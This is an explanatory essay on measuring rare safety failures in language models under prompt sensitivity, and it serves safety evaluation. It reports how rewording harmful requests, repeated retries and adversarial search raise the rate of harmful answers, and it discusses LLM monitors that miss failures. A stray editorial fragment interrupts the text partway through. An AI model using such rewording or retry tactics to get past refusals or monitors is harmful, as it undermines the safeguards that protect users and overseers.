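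*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles text so thoroughly that changing one letter gives an unrelated result. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. Suppose a program fails whenever the hash of its prompt, read as a number, is divisible by 1,000. Testing one prompt doesn't show whether the same prompt with an extra comma would fail, but in a large random sample about one prompt in 1,000 will fail. Similarly, a predictable share of the logistic map's values falls below 0.1.

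We can infer from one safe prompt that similar prompts are safe only if there is a limit on how fast h can change, such as a small Lipschitz constant. If changing one word could never raise the failure probability by more than 1 percentage point, a prompt that almost never fails would fail at most about 3 per cent of the time after three one-word changes.

The evidence suggests that any such limit would be too loose to be useful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ chance of giving a harmful answer. Replacing four words with near-synonyms raised the estimate to 28 per cent. That version was the riskiest of the 25, so it isn't typical,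 and estimates as small as 10⁻⁷ are hard to check. Large estimates are more reliable, because ordinary sampling from the riskiest rewordings also quickly produced harmful answers.

In the same experiment, estimates from a random 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewordings forecast the worst failure probabilities among the other 70 per cent well. The model was no less sensitive to wording in this test, but both groups came from the same mix of prompts. Because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups, the result is evidence about new wordings of familiar requests, not about new kinds of request.

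### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests. If its failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3 per cent. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but a rate of 0.3 per cent would produce about 30,000 failures in 10 million uses.

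Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to public safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520, and a test would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

Kaur argues that such tests are still informative about more common failures. A test of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely to find no failures if the failure rate is 0.5 per cent as if it is 1 per cent. It is only 1.3 times as likely to find none if the rate is 0.05 per cent as if it is 0.1 per cent, so finding none barely helps to distinguish those two rates.

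### Repeated runs of the same prompts

Writing prompts takes effort, so testers often run each one several times, but these runs aren't independent. Let ρ be the correlation between runs of the same prompt, which is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per prompt. For 100 prompts run 10 times each, with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 1,000 runs then count as about 182 independent tests, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.3 to about 1.6 per cent.

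Kaur warns that this method is rough and recommends a beta-binomial model, which assigns each prompt its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. With the same numbers, that model gives a bound of about 1.0 per cent. If some prompts fail about half the time and the rest never fail, the bound is about 1.5 per cent, the highest that a correlation of 0.5 allows. The rough method's bound is therefore slightly too cautious here, but close to the worst case.

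Finding ρ is the more serious problem. If every run passes, the results don't show how failures cluster, so the tester has to take the correlation from other tests or assume one. The most cautious assumption is a correlation of 1. In that case, 100 prompts count as 100 tests however often each one is run, and the bound is 3 per cent.

Adding more repeats helps only up to a point, because 100 prompts can never count as more than 200 independent tests if results from repeats of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used 90 prompts and 9,000 generations per model, then multiplied the measured failure rate by the expected number of uses to estimate the number of incidents. If the correlation were 0.5, those 9,000 generations would count as only 178 independent tests. In Wang's terms, repetition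 reduces prediction noise but not the data noise from the choice of prompts.

Published results often lack the detail needed for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, so we can't work out the failure rate per response, which is what matters to users. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were affected.

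### Failures concentrated in a few prompts

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 makes the model fail half the time, and the others never do. The overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, or about 5,000 failures in 10 million uses. A tester who runs 1,000 random prompts once each has about a 61% chance of seeing no failures, since (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The table compares this test with some alternatives. The bounds for repeated runs use the rough correction with a correlation of 0.5, which is about right for failures of this kind.

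| Test | Upper bound if nothing fails | Chance of missing the bad prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 0.30% | 61% |
| 100 prompts, 10 times each | 1.6% | 90% |
| 1,000 prompts, 10 times each | 0.16% | 37% |
| 10,000 prompts, once each | 0.03% | 0.7% |

For the same number of runs, new prompts are much better than repeats at revealing a problem, but running each prompt once can't show how concentrated the failures are. A test of 1,000 prompts would come out clean 61 per cent of the time whether every prompt had a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing or 1 in 2,000 prompts always failed. The difference matters to someone whose question is one of the bad prompts, because asking again is likely to produce another failure.

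Repeated runs can reveal such differences between prompts. For each of 313 harmful requests, Angell and colleagues compared one greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. The next table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
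| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, even a very accurate judge (the program that scored the answers) could inflate the figures in the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of the requests for a model that never failed. Olmo's figure is lower, which suggests that the judge was more accurate than this, at least on Olmo's answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors could affect their estimates.

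Nobody can run every prompt 10,000 times, so *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks at whether early results and similarities between prompts can show which prompts to retest. Similarity can guide the choice only if similar prompts tend to fail together, so this approach depends on some smoothness, which the simple bound doesn't need. The retested prompts are also not a random sample, so a tester can't use their results in the formula for independent tests.

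### Estimating failure rates too small to observe

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 by direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of runs. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often, and then correcting for the alteration. If P(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y and Q(y) is the altered model's, the estimate from k answers is

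(1/k) Σ F(yᵢ) P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose there is one bad answer, with a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one. Each time it appears, it counts as 0.001 of a failure. In 500 runs it should appear about 50 times, which gives 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. The original model would probably not have produced it at all in 500 runs.

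Angell and colleagues made their models less likely to refuse by adding a vector to the internal state. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary runs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it can still miss a kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measure how safety training changed the log probability of each token. They then amplify failures by reversing that change and continuing past the original model until failures become common. In one example, the model has to write code that compares two secret passwords, and it fails if it uses an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand ordinary runs typically contain no failures, but 124 of 1,024 amplified runs failed.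 To estimate the trained model's failure rate, they measure the slope of the log failure rate in the amplified range and extend a straight line back to the trained model.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. In tests on versions of Qwen3-8B, the method worked for rates down to about 10⁻⁵ with at most about 1,000 labelled runs. The method assumes a straight-line relationship, which breaks down once amplification makes failures very common, so it needs a carefully chosen starting point.

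These methods estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. Rewording the prompt can change that rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the failure rate in use unless the tester also averages over representative prompts.

Wu and Hilton varied the prompts instead and kept the decoding greedy. They generated random prompts from eight simple distributions, such as strings of Python code fragments, and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model. They got the true rates, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running the model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution.

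Two of their methods used importance sampling, which here means searching for prompts that produce the token. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each of the n observed internal vectors into two uncorrelated parts, recombines the parts in all n² ways, and counts how many of the resulting vectors would produce the token, so it doesn't need to find a prompt that does. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and all these methods beat direct sampling.

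Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no suitable prompt and returned an estimate of zero, while the decomposition gave estimates that were too high. Their own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It scored best in most comparisons that treated overestimates and underestimates alike, but the decomposition scored better when underestimates carried a heavy penalty. In a safety test, an estimate of zero for a real failure is probably the worst of these errors. All this work used models of one, two or four layers and counted a single token as the failure, so it is still far from estimating how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

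Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Suppose one prompt in ten gives an answer longer than 500 tokens, one in ten of those gives more than 1,000, and one in ten of those gives more than 2,000. The probability of an answer longer than 2,000 tokens is then 1 in 1,000. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to prompts, using only a model's replies. They estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce excessively long answers, and in some cases needed only 200 evaluations. They stress that the probabilities apply to the artificial prompts their program generates, not to real use.

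This approach is more efficient when the length of the answer varies smoothly with the vectors behind the prompts. The program makes small changes to the vectors behind the worst prompts found so far, to search for others that are at least as bad. If the answer's length after a small change were unrelated to its length before, the neighbours of a bad prompt would be no worse than random prompts, and the program would have little advantage over ordinary sampling.

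### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger set

A test can also miss a dangerous prompt because users will send far more prompts than the tester tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst one will be. They first measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let r(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. A result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

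−ln r(n) ≈ C n^(−b)

where C and b are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. For example, suppose −ln r is 8 for the worst prompt in 100 and 4 for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n halves it, so the forecast is 2 for the worst in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000. These numbers correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.03, 1.8, 14 and 37 per cent. A problem that looks negligible in a small test can thus become serious in a larger set of prompts.

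When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts at misuse, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their sample sizes, the share was 72 per cent. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. They mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is often extremely small. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

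This kind of forecast depends on the highest elicitation probabilities following a regular pattern, but not on neighbouring prompts having similar probabilities. It also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Because it uses only ten values, a different test sample can change the forecast considerably.

### Statistical certificates

A statistical certificate is a formal statement about how often a model fails on a defined set of random prompts. To produce one, the developer writes a program that generates prompts, runs the model on independent draws from it, and uses the number of failures to calculate a range for the failure rate. This range is often a Clopper–Pearson interval, which excludes rates that would make a result like the observed one too unlikely. For example, 2 failures in 1,000 tests give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.63 per cent,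 compared with 0.30 per cent if there are no failures.

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed a programming language for writing such generators. In a privacy test, they certified with 95 per cent confidence that Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under their adversarial prompts. In a separate test, the image-reading model Qwen-VL had at least a 90 per cent chance of responding incorrectly and unsafely to driving scenes with a right turn in the rain.

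They can also reproduce earlier certificates for fairness, reading comprehension, choice of software tools and safety in conversation. For conversations, the generator links harmful questions with related meanings into a network and follows random paths through it, asking one question at each turn. The test counts whole conversations, which are independent of one another, unlike the turns within them.

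Unlike a worst-case proof, a statistical certificate allows some failures, so it can cover models of any size, including those that outsiders can reach only through a public interface. It doesn't require the model's behavior to change smoothly as the prompt changes. But the certificate applies only to prompts from the generator, and a precise result for an unrealistic generator may be a poor guide to what users will experience.

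### When people's prompts differ from the test

Kaur points out that a clean result on one mix of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate for another mix unless some assumption links them. Every failure might involve a kind of prompt that users send often but the test almost never includes. One assumption that gives a weaker bound is that no prompt is more than 10 times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most 10 times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.3 per cent becomes 3 per cent.

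Prompts in standard tests can differ greatly from those users write. Kaur compared two similar test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with about 9,000 real chatbot queries. On a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with one another but only about 0.06 with the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks.

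One remedy is to test on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a way to do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI announced in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. They take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next response, and check the result. This gives them a forecast to compare with the failure rate after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method predicted error trends correctly 92 per cent of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. But trends are easier to predict than rates, and the method still needs very large samples to measure rare failures.

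Even a representative sample goes out of date when people start using a model differently. Wu and Hilton note that inputs too rare to matter in training can become common later. Prompt sensitivity can make this worse if the change is systematic. Suppose a popular app starts putting the same heading above every prompt. A model that responds smoothly should fail about as often as before, but in a sensitive model the heading could raise the failure rate across thousands of prompts. If users instead vary their wording at random, the model may fail on different prompts but at about the same overall rate.

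### People who search for bad prompts

A bound on the failure rate calculated from random prompts doesn't apply when someone is looking for a prompt that makes the model fail. They can try many wordings, keep the one that causes a failure and share it.

Sensitivity to wording makes this kind of search more worthwhile. One model might fail half the time on one wording in 1,000, while another fails 1 time in 2,000 on every wording. Someone who tries 1,000 random wordings once each has a 39 per cent chance of causing at least one failure in either model. A wording that worked will work again about half the time on the first model but only 1 time in 2,000 on the second, where it isn't worth sharing. But if every small edit changed the outcome unpredictably, a partial success would give no hint about what to try next.

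To learn about this risk, testers have to search too, and count the results differently. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each one after reading the last reply, has carried out only one test. That test can still provide strong evidence. Suppose it would find a failure in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. Finding no failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

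However, the campaign has to distinguish between the two kinds of model. If it also found failures in 85 per cent of acceptable models, finding nothing would be only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. To estimate these percentages, testers need to run the same campaign on models they already know are unsafe or acceptable, which developers rarely report doing.

### Long agent runs

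An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by searching files, running programs and reading the results. Each step changes what the model reads next, so a test on separate prompts may leave out many of the situations the agent will create. Small failure rates also add up over many steps. If each step had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of failure, 26 per cent of 100-step runs would contain at least one failure.

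Prompt sensitivity makes tests of separate steps less reliable for agents. One different token in an early step can lead the agent to open a different file or run a different command, and it then faces inputs that no tester chose. The simulation that Williams and colleagues use regenerates only the next response in an existing conversation, so it doesn't cover the later steps that the new model's response would lead to. They call tool use the hardest case, because a faithful test may have to reconstruct outside systems whose state keeps changing.

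Testing complete runs avoids this problem. If the tasks and their surroundings represent real use, and the runs are independent, the ordinary bound applies to the share of runs that fail, no matter how sharply the runs diverge from one another. But this testing can be slow, because each run might take hours, and 300 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent.

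Importance sampling might reduce the number of runs needed, and Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their method to conversations. They would have a second program play the user, and they would multiply the correction factors from all the turns. They haven't tested this, and the combined correction could vary widely between runs. If each turn's factor were either 1/2 or 2, the product after 20 turns could range from about one millionth to about one million, so a few runs could dominate the estimate.

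## What prompt sensitivity changes in safety evaluations and safety cases

In practice, a model's responses to the same request vary, and the judge marks answers inconsistently, so counting failures is difficult even before anyone rewords a prompt. How much this matters depends on what the developer is claiming.

### How often refusals change

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (A seed fixes the sequence of random draws.) A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests for which the label changed at least once.

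| Model | Five answers at temperature 0 | Five answers at temperature 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The wording of the requests never changed, so these figures don't measure prompt sensitivity. At temperature zero, the changes come from rounding and from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy answers to each of 154 requests, yet the judge labeled those answers inconsistently for nine of them.

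Many of the changes are between refusing and partly complying. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the average share of requests with a change falls from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent. Instability depends heavily on the subject. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label, which was true of 89 per cent of the 112 copyright requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. The model fully complied with copyright requests 45.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent for all of Llama's answers. If both figures describe the same answers, copyright requests account for almost all of the full compliance.

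Larsen recommends testing each prompt more often at higher temperatures. At temperature 1, a single Llama answer matched the majority label of five answers only 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.7 per cent under greedy decoding. But the majority label is a poor target for a safety test, where the compliance rate matters more. If a model complies with a request 30 per cent of the time, the majority label is "refusal", and extra runs only make that label more certain. Repeated runs are useful for finding prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

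Those prompts matter because users can retry. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers. For the median of those 454, a user would need about two attempts on average to get full compliance. The other 87 per cent never produced it, though 20 answers can't rule out a low rate of compliance.

### Judges that depend on their own prompts

Larsen had two judge models label the same 35,005 answers from Llama and Qwen 2.5. The judges agreed on 89.1 per cent of the answers, but one labelled 5.6 per cent as full compliance and the other 8.3 per cent. The measured failure rate was therefore about 50 per cent higher with the second judge.

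The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judge models on 880 items that people had already labelled. Each judge received every item under two equivalent instructions, such as one asking whether a statement is "factually correct" and another asking whether it is "accurate". Each instruction was also repeated with the same wording. The effect of rewording is how much less often the judge agrees with itself across the two wordings than when the same wording is repeated.

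Rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The average reduction was 5.7 points when they judged whether statements were true, 4.5 when they chose the response people preferred and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant passage. These averages exclude judges that agreed with themselves less than 90 per cent of the time on a task. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, only the reductions for coherence and truth clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest reduction that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider important in practice.

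Much of the difference between tasks comes from the rating scale. Grouping the coherence ratings into "high" and "low" cut the loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A safety judge may therefore be more consistent when answering a specific yes-or-no question than when giving a score. However, none of the four tasks involved judging harmful content, and none of the judges was an OpenAI model.

The measure has an awkward property. If a judge gives verdict k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other, the expected loss of agreement is

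½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Suppose a judge calls an answer unsafe 90 per cent of the time under one wording and 50 per cent under another. The loss of agreement from changing the wording is ½(0.4² + 0.4²), or 16 points. For a noisier judge, with probabilities of 70 and 50 per cent, the loss would be only 4 points. Noise can make a judge look less sensitive to wording. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku through agent software instead of calling it directly, its agreement across wordings on factual statements fell from 95.6 to 90.0 per cent. Its agreement with itself on the same wording fell further, from 100 to 91.0 per cent, so the measured loss shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0.

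Projections from Messing's test of safety ratings suggest that using three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent compared with one judge and one wording, but would take nine times as many judge calls. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the same three judges would take 120 times as many calls and cut the standard error by only about another 5 per cent. Averaging can't remove errors that all the judges share. If 1,000 tests produce no flagged failures, the usual upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate applies only to failures the judges would flag. If they flag half of the real failures, the upper bound on the real failure rate is 0.6 per cent.

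### "The model cannot do this"

text's source title if present; the eWeek title has none.
- Order: the consequence now directly follows the thresholds, and the reported rule change comes last.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
A developer may argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. If a test misses an ability, the model may go without safeguards it needs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules.

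Prompt sensitivity weakens this claim more than the others, because a bad prompt usually makes a model look less able than it is. One successful attack is enough to show that the ability exists, but an attack may fail only because the prompt was poor. Llama 3.3 70B failed almost every programming problem with Romanou and colleagues' word-level edits, and a tester who saw only that result might have concluded that it couldn't program. Messing excluded a faulty instruction that cut off many answers. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the same instruction would make a model look ignorant.

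Greedy decoding can also hide an ability. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) compared single greedy answers with sets of 8 to 32 sampled answers on two mathematics tests and one test of general reasoning. The samples included a correct answer to a large share of the school mathematics problems that the stronger models got wrong under greedy decoding. Suppose a model's most likely opening has a probability of 40 per cent and leads to a wrong answer, while three other openings have probabilities of 20 per cent each and lead to the right one. Greedy decoding always gives the wrong answer, even though 60 per cent of samples would be correct.

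However, counting a question as solved if any sample is right can exaggerate a model's ability. The reasoning test has yes-or-no questions, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The safety risk from one success in 16 depends on whether the user can recognize it. Someone attacking a computer can run every attempt and see which one works, but someone following instructions for making a toxin may have no safe way to check them.

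To support a claim that a model lacks an ability, testers have to try seriously to disprove it. If each new wording had an independent 20 per cent chance of revealing the ability, five wordings would miss it 33 per cent of the time and 20 would miss it about 1 per cent of the time. Real rewordings tend to fail together, so testers should also improve their prompts as they learn, provide suitable tools, allow retries and perhaps train the model on similar tasks. They should report the best result as well as the average. They can check the procedure by applying it to a model known to have the ability.

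In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute helped develop a template for applying this kind of safety case to cyber-attacks. The template starts with ways an attacker could cause harm, derives test tasks from them, and links the results to the main claim. Prompt sensitivity affects the inference from "the model failed these tasks" to "the model cannot do them".

### "It fails less often than X"

X may be a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, or the failure rate of another system. The statistics of sampled prompts show that sensitivity to wording doesn't invalidate a claim about the failure rate if the test prompts represent the ones people will use. Sensitivity becomes a problem when all the test questions use the same template, because the failure rate may differ with another template.

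Evaluators should vary the wording of prompts as users do, and include the resulting variation in the margin of error. When they compare two systems, they should use the same wordings and the same judges for both. The judges may still favour one system's style, so people should check a sample of the verdicts.

The length of the tasks in an evaluation also matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model built for long tasks. The trial revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It concluded that a useful evaluation should reflect both the mix of tasks in real deployment and how long they run. Adding paraphrases to a test of short tasks would not have met that standard.

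### "It behaves the same under rewording"

This claim is directly about prompt sensitivity. If it covers every possible wording, one counterexample refutes it. A developer could more easily defend a narrower claim, for instance that at most 2 per cent of the rewordings from a published generator turn a refusal into compliance. For small models and short lists of permitted changes, a certificate may cover every case.

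Even if the average is steady, the test also needs repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. Suppose a tester gives Llama five wordings of each of Larsen's requests at temperature 1, with one answer per wording, and the label changes for 25 per cent of the requests. That would be weak evidence of sensitivity to wording, because the label already changed for 23.6 per cent when Llama answered a single wording five times.

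*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) illustrates how hard these tests are to interpret. The study tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to medicine on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Between 98.1 and 99.4 per cent of responses to the original questions were "valid". This fell to about 96 per cent when medical terms were replaced with supposed synonyms, and to between 93.2 and 94.8 per cent when the sentence structure changed. In one example, a model diagnosed a 72-year-old smoker with chronic lung disease from the original description, but with fluid on the lungs from a restructured one.

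It isn't clear what "valid" means. Alkaeed treats the wrong diagnosis as invalid and describes the overall decline as a loss of accuracy, but 99 per cent would be an implausibly high score for GPT-3.5 if it measured correct answers. The reported figures also include 99.23 per cent, although a share of 100 responses should be a whole number. Some substitutions change the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope". So the study is weak evidence of how often a harmless rewording changes medical advice. Yang and colleagues' test with paraphrased medical exam questions is better evidence, although random sampling may explain some of the changed answers.

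A developer also has to define what counts as "the same". Joshi and colleagues use the term semantic stability for cases where the wording varies but the meaning or the outcome of a task stays the same. In medicine, this would allow two descriptions of the same treatment but not two different doses.

### "A past result can be reproduced"

Even if a model is sensitive to wording, an investigator can reproduce a result by using exactly the same prompt, but this requires a complete record. If an agent deletes the wrong files, for example, the record should include the full prompt with any hidden instructions, everything the agent's tools returned, the random seeds, and the versions of the model, software and hardware. Outside users may not have all of this. Joshi and colleagues point out that a provider can change the model behind an unchanged name, and that OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent"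 output even with a fixed seed. OpenAI's interface returns a system fingerprint to help users notice changes.

Reproducing a failure rate is less demanding than reproducing the exact outputs. If a test finds 5 failures in 1,000 runs and a repeat finds 9, the two results are compatible with the same underlying rate, even if every text is different. Joshi and colleagues call this distributional reproducibility, as opposed to bitwise determinism, in which repeated runs match exactly.

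Thinking Machines Lab treats differences between identical greedy runs as a bug to fix. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging, checking software updates and some audits, but they argue against making it the default. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides the rest. Angell and colleagues compared single greedy answers with 10,000 sampled ones and showed how much this can matter.

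This is a good argument against testing only greedy answers, but not against deterministic computation. A developer can make the arithmetic repeatable and still sample 1,000 answers with 1,000 recorded seeds. Those answers show the range of behaviour, and an auditor can reproduce any of them. Uncontrolled rounding is a poor substitute for sampling because it mostly affects near ties between tokens and depends on how busy the server is.

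Repeatable greedy answers can make a deployed model harder to misuse in some ways and easier in others. If a model complies with a request in 30 per cent of samples, someone who tries five times has an 83 per cent chance of success. With a repeatable greedy answer, retrying a refused prompt never helps, but Joshi and colleagues note that an exploit that works once will then work reliably. People may also get around a repeatable refusal by rewording the request, since Angell and colleagues found that a few near-synonyms can be enough to make a harmful answer far more likely.

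### Testing many wordings at a reasonable cost

Running 1,000 questions in 100 wordings takes 100,000 runs. PromptEval, a method that Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs only a small sample of the possible pairs of wording and question and estimates the rest. In its simplest form, it assumes that the chance of a correct answer to question q with wording w is

1 / (1 + exp(d_q − a_w))

where d_q is the question's difficulty and a_w measures how helpful the wording is. Each run gives information about both a wording and a question, so the method can estimate how well a wording would do on questions it was never paired with. On MMLU, it could accurately estimate the spread of scores across 100 wordings for about the cost of testing two wordings in full.

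The simple formula assumes that a helpful wording helps on every question. Sadrieh's results suggest that it doesn't, so this version may estimate the average score for each wording much better than it predicts which answers will change. It is also less suited to rare failures, because a small sample of pairs may contain none. Testers need other methods to find the worst wording of a dangerous request.

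Messing's method uses a small pilot to measure how much questions, wordings and repeats each contribute to the error. The tester then spends the remaining budget where it will reduce the error most. On 200 MMLU questions, this meant adding questions first and new wordings only when the questions ran out. With a large budget, the final error was about half that of running every question once with a single wording. At every budget, running each question three times with one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's allocation.

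### What current practice asks for

Published margins of error often leave out the variation caused by prompt wording. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found that none separated the variation due to prompts or temperature from the rest. In its system cards, which are its reports on its models, OpenAI calculates intervals by resampling the attempts at each problem, and it acknowledges that these intervals can be too narrow. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a computer's command line, the published intervals separated 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing allowed for differences in the software that runs the agent, including its instructions, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

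Official guidance has begun to address part of this. According to Messing's summary, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its accuracy more generally, and variation between questions from variation within a question. Separating the two kinds of variation requires repeated runs, but measuring the effect of wording also requires varied prompts.

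Safety cases for the most advanced models are at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits, so the evidence doesn't depend on one set of prompts.

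OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds safeguards outside the model, including sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. A safety case that relies on a sandbox is less exposed to prompt sensitivity, because a network block works the same way however someone words the request. If the safeguard is another language model that monitors the first, the safety case also has to account for the monitor's sensitivity to wording. Testing the monitor requires varied inputs and instructions, repeated runs, and a check on how many real failures it misses.
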